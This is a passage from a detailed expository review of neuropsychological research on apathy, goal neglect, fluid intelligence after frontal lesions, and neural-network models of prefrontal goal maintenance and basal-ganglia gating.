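| High sensitivity to effort (a = 1, k = 15) | 1.4, accepts | 0.4, refuses |

The second and third people each refuse one offer, so counting refusals wouldn't show that their reasons differ. Two offers are still too few to identify the reason, because a healthy person for whom resting is worth 1.9 instead of 1 would also refuse only the easy job, with no change in sensitivity to reward. Researchers need many combinations of reward and effort to tell these possibilities apart.

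In 2018, Campbell Le Heron and colleagues gave Parkinson's patients such a range of offers, both on and off their dopamine medication. Like the second person in the table, patients with apathy mostly refused offers of small rewards. The medication, by contrast, mainly made patients more willing to work hard for large rewards. This looks like a lower sensitivity to effort, but a stronger response to large rewards could also explain it.

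Sensitivity to reward can also change in someone with damage like that of Laplane's patients. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, tested a profoundly apathetic patient with small lesions in the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. He was insensitive to reward in two tasks that involved decisions about eye movements. Levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, partly restored his sensitivity, and a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors worked better. He also became more motivated and sociable. Moving the eyes takes very little effort, so an aversion to effort is unlikely to explain his initial insensitivity. But this is one patient, and his lesions particularly affected areas connected with the orbital and ventromedial cortex, which Levy and Dubois assign to the emotional form of apathy.

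*Disconnecting force from money* tested people with auto-activation deficit more directly. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients adjusted their grip to instructions about as well as people with Parkinson's disease did, and their skin response to the prospect of money was about as strong. Yet they didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake. This supports the view in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* that motivation is a separate function between emotion and action. It also shows that prompting doesn't repair everything, because patients in the money task were told when to squeeze and only had to decide how hard.

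Frontal damage has less uniform effects. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* reports on 19 people with medial frontal damage from bleeding around the brain, who could win up to 50 pence per trial for fast, accurate eye movements. On average, the prospect of money sped up their eye movements less than it did healthy people's, but a few patients responded unusually strongly.

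### Stimulating the midcingulate cortex

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and researchers can use these electrodes to stimulate an area and ask what the person feels. Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013), in *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, did this in two patients, stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Both patients felt that difficulty was approaching and were determined to get through it. One compared it to heading into a storm, and National Geographic quotes him as saying he felt he had to "push harder". Their heart rates rose, and they felt sensations in the chest and neck. According to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*, neither patient felt any of this when the researchers stimulated a point just five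 millimeters away or pretended to stimulate.

These controls make suggestion an unlikely cause. But two cases can't show how common the response is, and people with epilepsy may have unusual brains. The patients reported feeling determined, but people who feel determined can still give up, and the study didn't measure whether the patients would have kept at a boring or difficult task for longer.

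Larger studies have only partly filled the gap. Parvizi's group has since stimulated 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and a neighboring region in 63 people. The preprint *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports "complex" bodily experiences at about 13% of the sites. This category includes both the will to persevere and sensations of floating in space, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often stimulation produces determination. The study also isn't an independent replication, because its data include some of the group's earlier cases.

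*Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from 1,141 stimulation sites in 234 patients in Beijing. Only 15 responses were emotional, mainly laughter, tension, fear and fright, and determination isn't among them. A patient who reported "tension" might have felt something like the foreboding in Parvizi's cases, and the study lists another 46 responses only as "others", but a strong and common urge to persevere would probably have appeared in the list. Stimulation can even have nearly the opposite effect, as in *Switch-Off response to mid-cingulate cortex stimulation*, which describes a patient who became less alert and lost some control of movement each time. Parvizi's result is best treated as evidence that stimulating a small area can produce a feeling of determination in some people, not that the area is a center for perseverance.

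### Not starting, giving up and being diverted

Clinicians can describe three different failures to complete a task as poor motivation, but each needs a different measure. For example, if dinner isn't ready at seven, the host may never have started cooking, may have stopped when the sauce became difficult, or may have gone to repair a drawer instead.

Failure to start is measured by how long a person waits before acting, with and without a prompt. Failure to start best describes the patients of Laplane and Dubois, who could carry out plans under pressure.

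Testing when an animal gives up requires a task that gets harder. In *Stimulation in the Rat Anterior Insula and Anterior Cingulate*, Silva, Porter and Hillman (2021) designed one in which rats pull a rope 30 centimeters to get food. After every ten successful pulls, the experimenters add 45 grams to the rope. A rat can quit at any time, and the weight at that point is its score. A rat that quits at 90 grams has started and then given up, unlike one that never touches the rope, which has failed to start.

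A study of healthy people suggests that starting and sustaining effort can change separately. In *Vagus nerve stimulation boosts the drive to work for rewards*, Neuser, Teckentrup and colleagues (2020) stimulated the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear while people worked for food or money. People increased their effort faster with stimulation, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that they maintained it better.

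A person diverted from a task is still active, so the things to measure are what he does instead and whether he returns to the task. Patients with utilization behavior are one example. Another is a patient who learns the rule in a card-sorting test and then loses it while it still works. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* cites a review by Stuss and Brian Levine that connects this error with damage to the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex, perhaps because such patients are more susceptible to interference. The same review connects trouble changing rules with damage higher up.

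People can also stop early because they think they have finished, as Goel's patients may have done with their financial plans. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) found that damage to the anterior cingulate disturbs an electrical signal that accompanies reaching a goal. If the brain uses this signal to decide when to stop, damage could make people quit too soon or carry on too long, even with their drive intact. An examiner can check for this by asking patients who stop early whether they think the task is finished.

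## General intelligence and how much of the impairment it explains

EVR, the three patients of Shallice and Burgess, and Laplane's inactive patients all seemed to have kept their intelligence. If they had, their impairments must have come from losing something else. John Duncan, who had already linked goal neglect to g, suspected that many such patients had lost intelligence too, and that clinicians had used the wrong test to look for the loss.

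Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, describe patients who had superior IQs on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the test clinicians used most, but showed impairments of 20 to 60 points on tests of fluid intelligence. The Wechsler total can stay high because it includes tests of crystallized intelligence. Even a 20-point impairment is large, since one standard deviation is 15 points on most IQ scales.

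The evidence came from very few people. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) reports that three patients with frontal damage had a substantial gap between the two kinds of score, and five patients with damage elsewhere did not. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a later study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and low scores on Matrix Reasoning, a Wechsler subtest much like Raven's Matrices.

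Even so, a normal score doesn't rule out a decline in fluid intelligence. A man with an IQ of 130 who loses 30 points will score 100, which is average. VB's normal score on Raven's Matrices shows that he could reason about as well as most people, but he may have reasoned better before his injury.

### One process or an average of many

In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor, g, contributes to success in every cognitive test. In Duncan's version, g largely reflects the process of building a task model. Damage to that process should hurt performance on nearly every task, and most of all on new and complicated ones.

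Godfrey Thomson's rival theory is that an intelligence test draws on many separate processes and the score reflects their combined activity. In that case, g resembles a decathlete's total score, which is useful even though no single ability produces it. Raven's Matrices, for example, might require several executive functions that depend on different parts of the frontal lobes.

The theories make different predictions about patients and healthy people who have the same fluid intelligence. Suppose, following Thomson, that fluid intelligence is the average of just two functions, switching and updating. These scores are invented:

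| | Switching | Updating | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Patient before the injury | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Patient after losing four points of switching | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The patient now matches the healthy person on fluid intelligence, but does worse at switching and better at updating. The patient is better at updating because only someone who started with high scores could lose so much and still average 10. In general, if a test averages n functions and damage lowers one of them by d points, the patient should outscore matched healthy people by d/n on each of the others. The advantage here is two points with two functions, but it would be only 0.4 with ten, which a small study would almost certainly miss.

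If Spearman is right, then on any test that patients fail only because they have lost g, they should do as well as healthy people matched to them for fluid intelligence. They should do worse only if the damage has also removed something separate from g.

### Comparing people with equal fluid intelligence

*Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) made this comparison with 44 patients with frontal damage and 33 healthy people of similar age and estimated premorbid IQ. The patients averaged 91 on the Culture Fair test, and the healthy people averaged 104. Both groups also took card-sorting and verbal fluency tests.

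Few patients have an exact match in a group of 33, so the researchers adjusted the scores statistically:

adjusted difference = (patients' mean − healthy mean) − b × (patients' Culture Fair mean − healthy Culture Fair mean).

Here b is the change in test score associated with each additional Culture Fair point among people in the same group. The patients made 4.9 more card-sorting errors than the healthy people. The published figures imply that b was about −0.32 errors per point, so the 13-point gap in fluid intelligence accounts for about 4.2 of those errors and leaves 0.7 unexplained. On the fluency test, the patients produced eight fewer words in total across three letters. By the same calculation, the intelligence gap accounts for about 4.5 of the missing words and leaves 3.5 unexplained.

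Neither deficit was statistically significant after adjustment for fluid intelligence, and Roca and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence entirely explains both. That conclusion is fair for card sorting but too strong for fluency, where nearly half the gap remained and narrowly missed significance (P = 0.07).

A second experiment gave a wider range of tests to 21 of the patients and a different group of 25 healthy people. The Hotel task was a longer version, with five jobs in 15 minutes. In the Proverbs test, people explained the meaning of three proverbs. The Faux Pas test had 20 short stories, in half of which someone unintentionally says something hurtful. In the Hayling test, people had to complete each sentence with a word that made no sense in it. In the Go–No go test, they had to tap the table once when the examiner tapped once, but do nothing when the examiner tapped twice.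 In the Iowa Gambling Task, they chose cards from four decks, two of which gave larger wins but lost money in the long run.

| | Patients | Healthy people | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting: errors | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Fluency: words for three letters | 34.1 | 42.1 | No |
| Iowa Gambling: safe minus risky choices | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
| Hotel: deviation from the ideal times | 585 s | 319 s | Yes |
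| Proverbs, out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Faux Pas, out of 20 | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Hayling, out of 6 | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Go–No go, out of 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |

The deficits that remained after adjusting for Culture Fair scores might be there only because the test measures g imperfectly. The test correlates 0.81 with a general factor, so about a third of the variation in its scores comes from something else, and adjusting for it will remove too little of g's effect. This could matter for Go–No go, where the remaining difference was small, but it is unlikely to explain the Hotel deficit. Ignoring sign, Hotel scores correlated only 0.25 with the Culture Fair test, compared with 0.61 for card sorting, so even a perfect measure of g would probably account for only a modest part of the patients' 266 extra seconds.

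The adjustment can also remove too much. If switching between ideas helps people solve Culture Fair puzzles, a patient who has lost the ability to switch will score badly on both the puzzles and card sorting. The adjustment would then wrongly attribute the loss of switching to g. Roca and colleagues looked for the pattern that Thomson's theory predicts and found little sign of it. Card-sorting and fluency scores also didn't depend on which part of the frontal lobes was damaged. But they acknowledge that this doesn't refute Thomson, since existing tests may not isolate the separate functions well enough for the pattern to appear.

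They also asked whether the five remaining deficits had a common source. For each person, they calculated how far each score fell below what fluid intelligence predicted. These shortfalls correlated with damage to the front part of the right frontal lobe (r = −0.59 between average performance and the amount of damage there), but not with damage to any other quarter of the frontal lobes. The researchers suggest that the five tests all require a change of context or perspective. In the Hotel task, for instance, people have to set aside the job they are doing to consider the whole task.

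This suggestion is based on 21 patients, whose shortfalls on different tests were only weakly related. The median correlation between pairs of tests was 0.14 among the patients alone and 0.28 among the healthy people. Smith and colleagues later found almost no relation among their lifelike tests. The five deficits may therefore have less in common than we would expect from their shared location.

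The same research group has since repeated the comparison in other conditions. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarizes similar results for Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia, with multitasking tests as the most consistent exception. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*, adjusting for fluid intelligence removed the deficits in card sorting, fluency and Trail Making B, but not the deficit in the Faux Pas test. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weaker evidence against a flaw in the adjustment, because all these studies use it.

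### The multiple-demand network

If one process contributes to so many tests, some brain tissue should serve it, and the best candidate is the multiple-demand network. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists its main parts: a strip along the outer side of the frontal lobe, the front of the insula (a fold of cortex beneath it), two areas involved in controlling movement and gaze, and a groove in the parietal lobe. Imaging studies find these regions active when people hold items in memory, suppress a response, switch attention or do many other demanding tasks. Duncan and colleagues add that the regions become steadily more active as people receive new task instructions, as expected if these regions build the task model that fails in goal neglect.

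In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients with long-standing brain damage to test whether fluid intelligence depends on the network, which activity in the network can't show. To estimate how much each patient had lost, they used data from healthy people to predict the patient's fluid intelligence from age and a reading test, then compared the prediction with the patient's actual score. Damage within the network predicted the size of the loss, but damage outside it did not.

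Damage to language regions might have caused the loss, because these regions lie right next to parts of the network and some philosophers and psychologists think that complex thought depends on language. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) examined this in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, using scans of healthy people. For each point in the brain, they calculated what proportion of 63 people showed activation there during a demanding spatial memory task, and what proportion of 220 people showed it while reading sentences. They then weighted each patient's lesion by these proportions. For example, ten cubic centimeters of damage in tissue that 40% of people use for the memory task would count as four cubic centimeters of damage to the network.

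Weighted damage to the multiple-demand network predicted loss of fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), but weighted damage to the language regions did not (r = 0.04). After adjustment for fluid intelligence, language damage predicted poor fluency scores (r = −0.28) and multiple-demand damage did not. This double dissociation makes total lesion size an unlikely explanation for either result.

The 2018 study reanalyzed the same 80 patients as the 2010 one, so it is not a replication. The correlation is also weak. At −0.30, it means that weighted damage to the network accounts for about 9% of the variation in loss. Estimating earlier ability from a reading test adds a lot of noise, and damage to the fibers connecting the regions may matter as much as damage to the regions themselves. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), a separate study of 241 patients,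 linked g to damage in such fibers, in frontal and parietal cortex, and in the frontal pole.

### The case for the right frontal lobe

Cipolotti and colleagues got a different result in the largest lesion study of fluid intelligence. They compared 146 patients with frontal damage, 81 with damage elsewhere and 165 healthy people on the 12 easier items of Raven's Advanced Matrices. The frontal patients were impaired, and those with right frontal damage did worse than those with left. Patients with damage elsewhere, including the parietal lobes, scored like healthy people. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage in the multiple-demand network made a difference to scores.

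A mapping method that allows for neighboring areas being damaged together pointed to a network in the right hemisphere. This network included the middle and lower parts of the outer frontal lobe and the strips on either side of the boundary with the parietal lobe, with a weak contribution from the upper parietal lobe.

The finding about the multiple-demand network is weaker evidence against Duncan's view than it looks. Of the patients with scans, 153 had some damage in the network and only 23 had none, so the comparison group was small. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the network's involvement as the share of a lesion that fell inside it. On this measure, a tiny lesion wholly inside the network counts as 100%, while a huge one that destroys half the network might count as 30%. Woolgar and colleagues measured the volume of damage, which is a better guide to how much of the network a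 patient has lost.

Other differences between the studies could also matter. Cipolotti and colleagues tested patients about eight months after injury on average, while Woolgar's patients had been injured at least two years earlier. Cipolotti and colleagues also excluded people with marked language or perceptual problems. The right frontal areas they identified partly overlap with the multiple-demand network, so the studies disagree mainly over whether the parietal lobes and the left hemisphere are necessary.

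In an earlier study by the same team, right frontal damage lowered scores on Raven's Advanced Matrices but not on a verbal test of fluid intelligence, and left frontal damage did the reverse. If that result holds up in a larger sample, parts of fluid intelligence can be damaged separately, and Thomson's theory will look better than Spearman's.

In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, much the same team (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the right frontal result extends to other kinds of reasoning. They recruited 247 patients (102 with mainly frontal damage and 74 with mainly posterior damage) and 81 healthy people. In the analogy test, people chose which of two sets of colored numbers followed the same rule as a third set. Sometimes the rule applied to a different feature, so that numbers increasing in value matched colors increasing in intensity.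 In the deduction test, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. Some questions had no determinate answer. For example, knowing that Ann is taller than Ben and that Ann is taller than Carol doesn't settle whether Ben is taller than Carol.

Frontal patients did worse than both other groups on analogies, and worse than healthy people on deductions. Patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage on analogies and indeterminate deductions, but not on determinate deductions. The mapping linked performance on both tests, and on Raven's Matrices, to the same right frontal network.

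The deduction results need checking, partly because there were only six indeterminate questions. The abstract also gives the same test statistic for deduction as the 2022 paper gave for Raven's Matrices, with more degrees of freedom than the later study's sample allows, so it is probably a copying error. The analogy results don't have this problem. They suggest that several reasoning tests share a process, as Spearman would expect, but that it is located in a smaller and more one-sided brain area than Duncan proposes. Mole and colleagues prefer to see reasoning as one of several separable frontal abilities.

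### Why the results for fluency disagree

Fluency was the weakest of Roca's cases, and later studies of frontal patients found a fluency deficit that remained after the adjustment. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, tested 39 patients and 46 healthy people. The patients produced an average of 31 words, compared with 50 for the healthy people. This difference and a smaller one on the Stroop test both remained highly significant after adjustment for Raven's scores.

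The comparison within the patient group is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend much on the adjustment. Patients with left frontal damage produced 27 words and those with right frontal damage produced 38, although the left-sided group scored slightly higher on Raven's Matrices. A loss of fluid intelligence therefore can't explain why the left-sided group produced fewer words.

In *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* (2020), Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 53 frontal patients. Their measure of fluid intelligence was poorly suited to this purpose. Instead of Raven's Matrices, 26 of the patients took the performance part of the Wechsler scale, a test that Duncan and colleagues had criticized in 1995. As a group, the patients showed no significant loss of fluid intelligence, so adjusting for it could remove little of their impairment.

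The same study counted errors in which patients broke the rules of the fluency tests even though they had clearly understood them. A total score does not show these errors. The patients who made them tended to have damage to the left anterior cingulate and to the fibers that join the hemispheres.

The choice of patients probably explains much of the disagreement. Roca's main experiment had 14 patients with damage mainly to the outer right frontal lobe, but only seven with damage mainly to the outer left. Only two of those seven had substantial damage to area 44, the part of Broca's area that other studies link to fluency. A sample with so little damage there would mainly show the effect of reduced general intelligence on fluency. Woolgar found that damage to language regions predicts fluency even after accounting for fluid intelligence. This fits the explanation, and it comes from Duncan's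 own collaborators.

### Executive functions in healthy people

Healthy people provide a check that doesn't depend on where strokes and tumors happen to occur. In their study of shifting, updating and inhibition, Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students three tasks for each function. They then estimated how the functions themselves correlate, after removing whatever is peculiar to single tasks:

| | Correlation | Shared variance |
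|---|---|---|
| Shifting and updating | 0.56 | 31% |
| Updating and inhibition | 0.63 | 40% |
| Shifting and inhibition | 0.42 | 18% |

Miyake called this mixture of overlap and independence the unity and diversity of executive functions.

The overlap between updating, inhibition and shifting is not simply g. In 2006 Naomi Friedman, Miyake and colleagues compared these three functions with fluid intelligence in more than 200 young adults. Updating correlated strongly with it (0.64), inhibition weakly (0.29), and shifting hardly at all (0.13). In their later model, a common factor influences all the tasks, and updating and shifting each have an additional factor. Inhibition has no separate factor because the common one accounts for it completely. Miyake and Friedman interpret the common factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to guide other processing, which is close to Duncan's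 view of g.

Fluid intelligence explained the card-sorting deficit in Roca's patients, even though card sorting is supposed to test shifting, which is only weakly linked to intelligence. The patients may have failed mainly because they had trouble working out the rules, which is a reasoning problem, rather than because they couldn't abandon an old rule. Their errors were no more perseverative than those of healthy people.

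Correlations among students can't show which abilities brain damage will impair separately. Two abilities may correlate because schooling or general health affects both, even if they depend on different brain tissue. Students also vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to make correlations smaller.

### What a loss of g leaves unexplained

A loss of g explains nearly all of the impairment in card sorting in the patients who have been compared this way. It probably also explains a good deal of goal neglect, which is more common in people with low Culture Fair scores. It explains much less of people's trouble dividing their time between several jobs, and Smith's patients still did worse than healthy people on the Hotel task after a similar adjustment.

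It is harder to judge how much general intelligence explains impairments in the other capacities. It may matter for open-ended planning, but the evidence from Goel's patients is thin. VB's Raven's score makes it difficult to attribute his missed cues to poor reasoning. Laplane's patients could carry out plans when someone pressed them, so a loss of reasoning is unlikely to have caused their inactivity, even if the tests used to judge their intellect intact would have missed a moderate decline.

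Roca and colleagues recommend that clinicians compare a patient's fluid intelligence with its estimated earlier level, and add at least one test on which g doesn't explain the impairment. To test whether following a plan is separate from g, the most useful patient would be one who has lost 30 points of fluid intelligence but still divides 15 minutes well among five jobs. The evidence so far is only half of a double dissociation, because it comes mostly from people who reason well enough but manage their time badly.

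## Models of how prefrontal cortex keeps a goal active

Duncan's task model describes what people have to keep in mind to follow instructions. It doesn't explain how neurons could keep it there, or why people sometimes remember a rule but don't act on it. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to answer both questions with small neural networks. Strokes and tumors rarely damage just one part of the brain, but researchers can damage one part of a network at a time and see which abilities fail together.

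### Goals as a bias on competition

*An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) presents the best-known theory. Its premise is that pathways in the brain compete to control behavior, and the one with the strongest support wins. The theory treats a goal as a pattern of activity that prefrontal neurons sustain while the goal applies. This activity sends extra input, called top-down bias, to the pathways that suit the goal, so a weak pathway can beat a strong one.

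Their example is a visitor about to cross a street in England. In most countries it is safer to look left first, but in England it is safer to look right. As long as the visitor keeps in mind that he is in England, prefrontal activity biases him toward looking right. If that activity lapses after a few streets, he looks left again, although he could still say which country he is in. If he stays long enough, practice strengthens the pathway for looking right until it no longer needs prefrontal support.

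Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railroad switch operator, who sets the route but doesn't carry the freight. This would explain why frontal damage often spares the individual steps of an activity but disrupts their organization, as in a patient who stirred his coffee and then added the cream. Norman and Shallice's supervisory system also works only by biasing a competition, but Miller and Cohen describe the bias more specifically.

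In Miller and Cohen's theory, attention and inhibition, which psychologists often treat as separate executive functions, are two effects of the same bias. Competing pathways suppress one another, so whatever strengthens one weakens the rest. A patient who can't concentrate on the color and one who can't suppress the word may therefore have the same fault.

The main evidence comes from recordings in monkeys. Some prefrontal neurons keep firing while the monkey has to remember a signal that has disappeared, even when distracting items appear during the delay. These recordings show that prefrontal cortex has the kind of activity needed to keep a goal active, but not that this activity controls behavior. To argue that it does, Miller and Cohen rely on the effects of frontal damage and on network models that reproduce those effects.

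### The Stroop network

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built the most important of these networks. It has one pathway for ink colors and another for words, and both lead to the same two responses, "red" and "green". Each pathway has a layer of intermediate units between stimulus and response. Two task units, one for naming colors and one for reading words, send input to the intermediate units of their own pathway. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often as on colors, because people practice reading more than naming colors. This made the word pathway stronger.

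An intermediate unit's activation is

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−net)), where net = stimulus input + task input − 4.

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The −4 is a resting bias that keeps the unit on the flat bottom part of the curve, where a stimulus has little effect. Task input of 4 cancels the bias and moves the unit to the steep middle part. A stimulus input of 2 then raises activation by 0.38, compared with 0.10 at rest. The task unit makes the color pathway more responsive to whatever color is there, but doesn't supply the answer "red".

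Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink and the task is to name the ink color. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the color supply an input of 2 and the word an input of 4, and let the more active unit determine the response. The word unit gets no task input, so its net input is 0 and its activation is 0.50.

| Task input to the color unit | Its net input | Its activation | Word unit | Response |
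|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | "green" (wrong) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | "red" (right) |

Without a goal, the stronger, habitual pathway controls the response. With a goal at half strength, the two pathways are evenly matched, and random noise determines the response. The weaker pathway controls the response reliably only when the goal is strong.

The Stroop effect is lopsided in this example because the word unit is more active during color naming than the color unit is during reading. When the task is to name colors, the word unit is still at 0.50, enough to slow the response. When the task is to read, the word unit rises to 0.98 and the color unit stays at 0.12, so the ink color hardly affects the response. Healthy people show the same pattern. They read a color word in about 350 to 450 milliseconds whatever its ink color, but take 550 to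 650 to name a color, and about 100 more if the word conflicts. The full network reproduced these results. Its learned stimulus inputs were closer together than those in the example (2.20 for colors and 2.63 for words), but its word pathway also had stronger connections to the responses.

An experiment by Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar showed that color naming isn't difficult in itself. They taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by color names. After one day of practice, the color of a shape interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming its color. After 20 days, the interference was mainly in the other direction. The network reproduced this reversal when given the same amount of practice. Halfway through training, however, when the two tasks were about equally strong, they interfered with each other less in the network than in people.

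A goal therefore has to be stronger to guide behavior when it competes with a stronger habit. A patient may fail a test because the goal is weak or because the competing habit is unusually strong, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The network also doesn't model how people interpret a task instruction, which is a large gap. Cohen and colleagues wanted to explain how an instruction affects processing once it is in place, so they switched on the correct task unit themselves. The network therefore can't model someone misunderstanding a rule or confusing it with another. It can model a patient who fails to keep a goal active, but not Bhandari and Duncan's finding that a rule is more likely to lose its influence when the same sub-task has other rules.

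### Holding a goal and replacing it

A goal has to survive distraction, but it also has to give way when circumstances change. A cook who is watching a sauce should ignore the radio and respond to the smoke alarm. A simple formula shows why both are hard to achieve at once:

m(t) = g·x(t) + (1 − g)·m(t−1).

Here m(t) is what memory holds now, m(t−1) is what it held a moment ago, x(t) is the new input, and g is how open the gate is, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The units in the Stroop network average their input over time using a formula of the same form, but with g fixed.

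Suppose memory holds a goal at a strength of 1. In one test, ten irrelevant inputs arrive, each with a value of 0. In another, the goal changes, and ten inputs in a row support the new goal.

| Gate | Old goal left after ten irrelevant inputs | Strength of the new goal after ten relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Always 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0 for irrelevant inputs, 1 for relevant ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |

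With a fixed gate, anything that improves holding a goal makes updating it worse. Only a gate that opens and closes at the right times can do both. Miller and Cohen point out that these two ways of failing match the typical effects of prefrontal damage, which are perseveration (too little updating) and distractibility (updating at the wrong time).

A theory of gating has to explain what determines when the gate opens. If it leaves this to an inner supervisor, it still has to explain how the supervisor decides. Cohen, Todd Braver and others proposed that dopamine signals the gate to open. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when something unexpected predicts a reward. In Miller and Cohen's example, someone walking to work notices a $20 bill on the ground and has to set aside the goal of getting to work for long enough to pick it up. Dopamine also strengthens connections that have just led to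 success. If opening the gate in some situation leads to success, the gate becomes more likely to open there next time, so the system can learn when to update without a supervisor.

However, a single dopamine signal that reaches the whole prefrontal cortex would open every gate at once, and people often need to update one goal while keeping another. A chess player, for example, has to change the next move while keeping the strategy. Miller and Cohen listed this kind of selective updating as an unsolved problem and suspected that the solution involved the basal ganglia.

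### How the basal ganglia could learn to open the gate

Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank developed that suggestion in *Making working memory work* (2006), whose stated aim was to do away with the inner supervisor, or homunculus. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model* describes the division of labor: the prefrontal cortex holds information, the basal ganglia gate it, and bursts and dips of dopamine train the gating. The prefrontal units form groups that the model can update separately. The model works roughly like this:

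1. A new item arrives, and each prefrontal group could store it or keep what it already has.
2. For each group, "Go" neurons in the basal ganglia favor opening the gate and "NoGo" neurons favor keeping it closed.
3. If Go wins, the basal ganglia briefly stop inhibiting the thalamus, and the group takes in the new item. Otherwise it holds on to the old one.
4. If the outcome is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go neurons that were active. If it is worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens NoGo.

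One of their test tasks shows why separate gates matter. The model receives a stream of digits and letters. If the latest digit was a 1, it has to respond to an X that follows an A, and if it was a 2, to a Y that follows a B. The model therefore has to keep the digit in memory across several pairs of letters while constantly updating its memory for the latest letter. With a single gate, letting in the A would overwrite the 1.

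Frank and his colleagues derived predictions about Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Without medication, patients have too little dopamine for strong bursts, so NoGo should dominate. Their gates should open too rarely, and they should learn poorly from success but normally from failure. Medication should help the Go side, but it also keeps dopamine high when it would normally dip. Medicated patients should therefore learn well from success and poorly from failure, and may let in irrelevant information.

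In 2004 Frank, Lauren Seeberger and O'Reilly tested the predictions about learning. Patients learned through repeated choices which symbol in each of several pairs was correct more often. The researchers then paired the symbols in new ways. Medicated patients were better at choosing the symbol that had been correct most often, and unmedicated patients were better at avoiding the one that had been wrong most often. A general improvement or decline from medication can't explain this pattern.

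The result supports the model's account of dopamine more than its account of goals, because choosing between symbols doesn't require people to keep a rule in mind despite distraction. Tamara Shiner and colleagues reported in 2012 that such choices depended on whether patients were medicated during the test, not during learning. If so, dopamine may change how people use what they have learned, and step 4 of the model needs other support.

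In a different model, from *Dopamine modulation in the basal ganglia locks the gate to working memory* (Gruber, Dayan and colleagues, 2006), dopamine helps to start a memory and then protects it against noise. A loss of dopamine would then make patients lose goals rather than get stuck on them. In both models the basal ganglia control access to working memory, but a patient's diagnosis alone won't show which way the gate has failed.

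### The AX test: keeping a goal ready or retrieving it late

A test that distinguishes losing a goal from failing to replace it would be useful. Cohen, Braver and others adapted an old test of vigilance for a closely related purpose. In the AX continuous performance test, letters appear one at a time, with a gap of a few seconds between a cue and the letter that follows it. The person presses a target key for an X that follows an A, and another key for everything else. About 70% of the pairs are AX, so people come to expect an X after an A and get used to pressing the target key when they see an X.

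Braver distinguishes two ways of doing this. In proactive control, a person uses the cue to prepare and stays prepared through the gap. In reactive control, the person does not stay prepared, and recalls the cue when the next letter appears. The two lead to different mistakes. "B" stands for any cue other than A, and "Y" for any second letter other than X.

| Pair | Usual share | Right key | Keeping the goal ready | Retrieving it late |
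|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 70% | Target | Easy | Slower |
| AY | 10% | Other | Hard, because the person expects an X | Easier |
| BX | 10% | Other | Easy, because the B has ruled out a target | Hard, because the X suggests the target key |
| BY | 10% | Other | Easy | Easy |

The AY pairs help distinguish a specific problem with goal maintenance from a general decline. A person who is slow, confused or low in fluid intelligence should do worse on all the harder pairs, whereas a person who has trouble only with keeping the goal ready should do worse on BX but *better* on AY. In 2001, Braver and colleagues gave versions of the test to 81 older and 175 young adults, and the older adults did worse on BX and better on AY. An improvement is hard to produce by accident, so this is stronger evidence for a specific loss than another low score would be.

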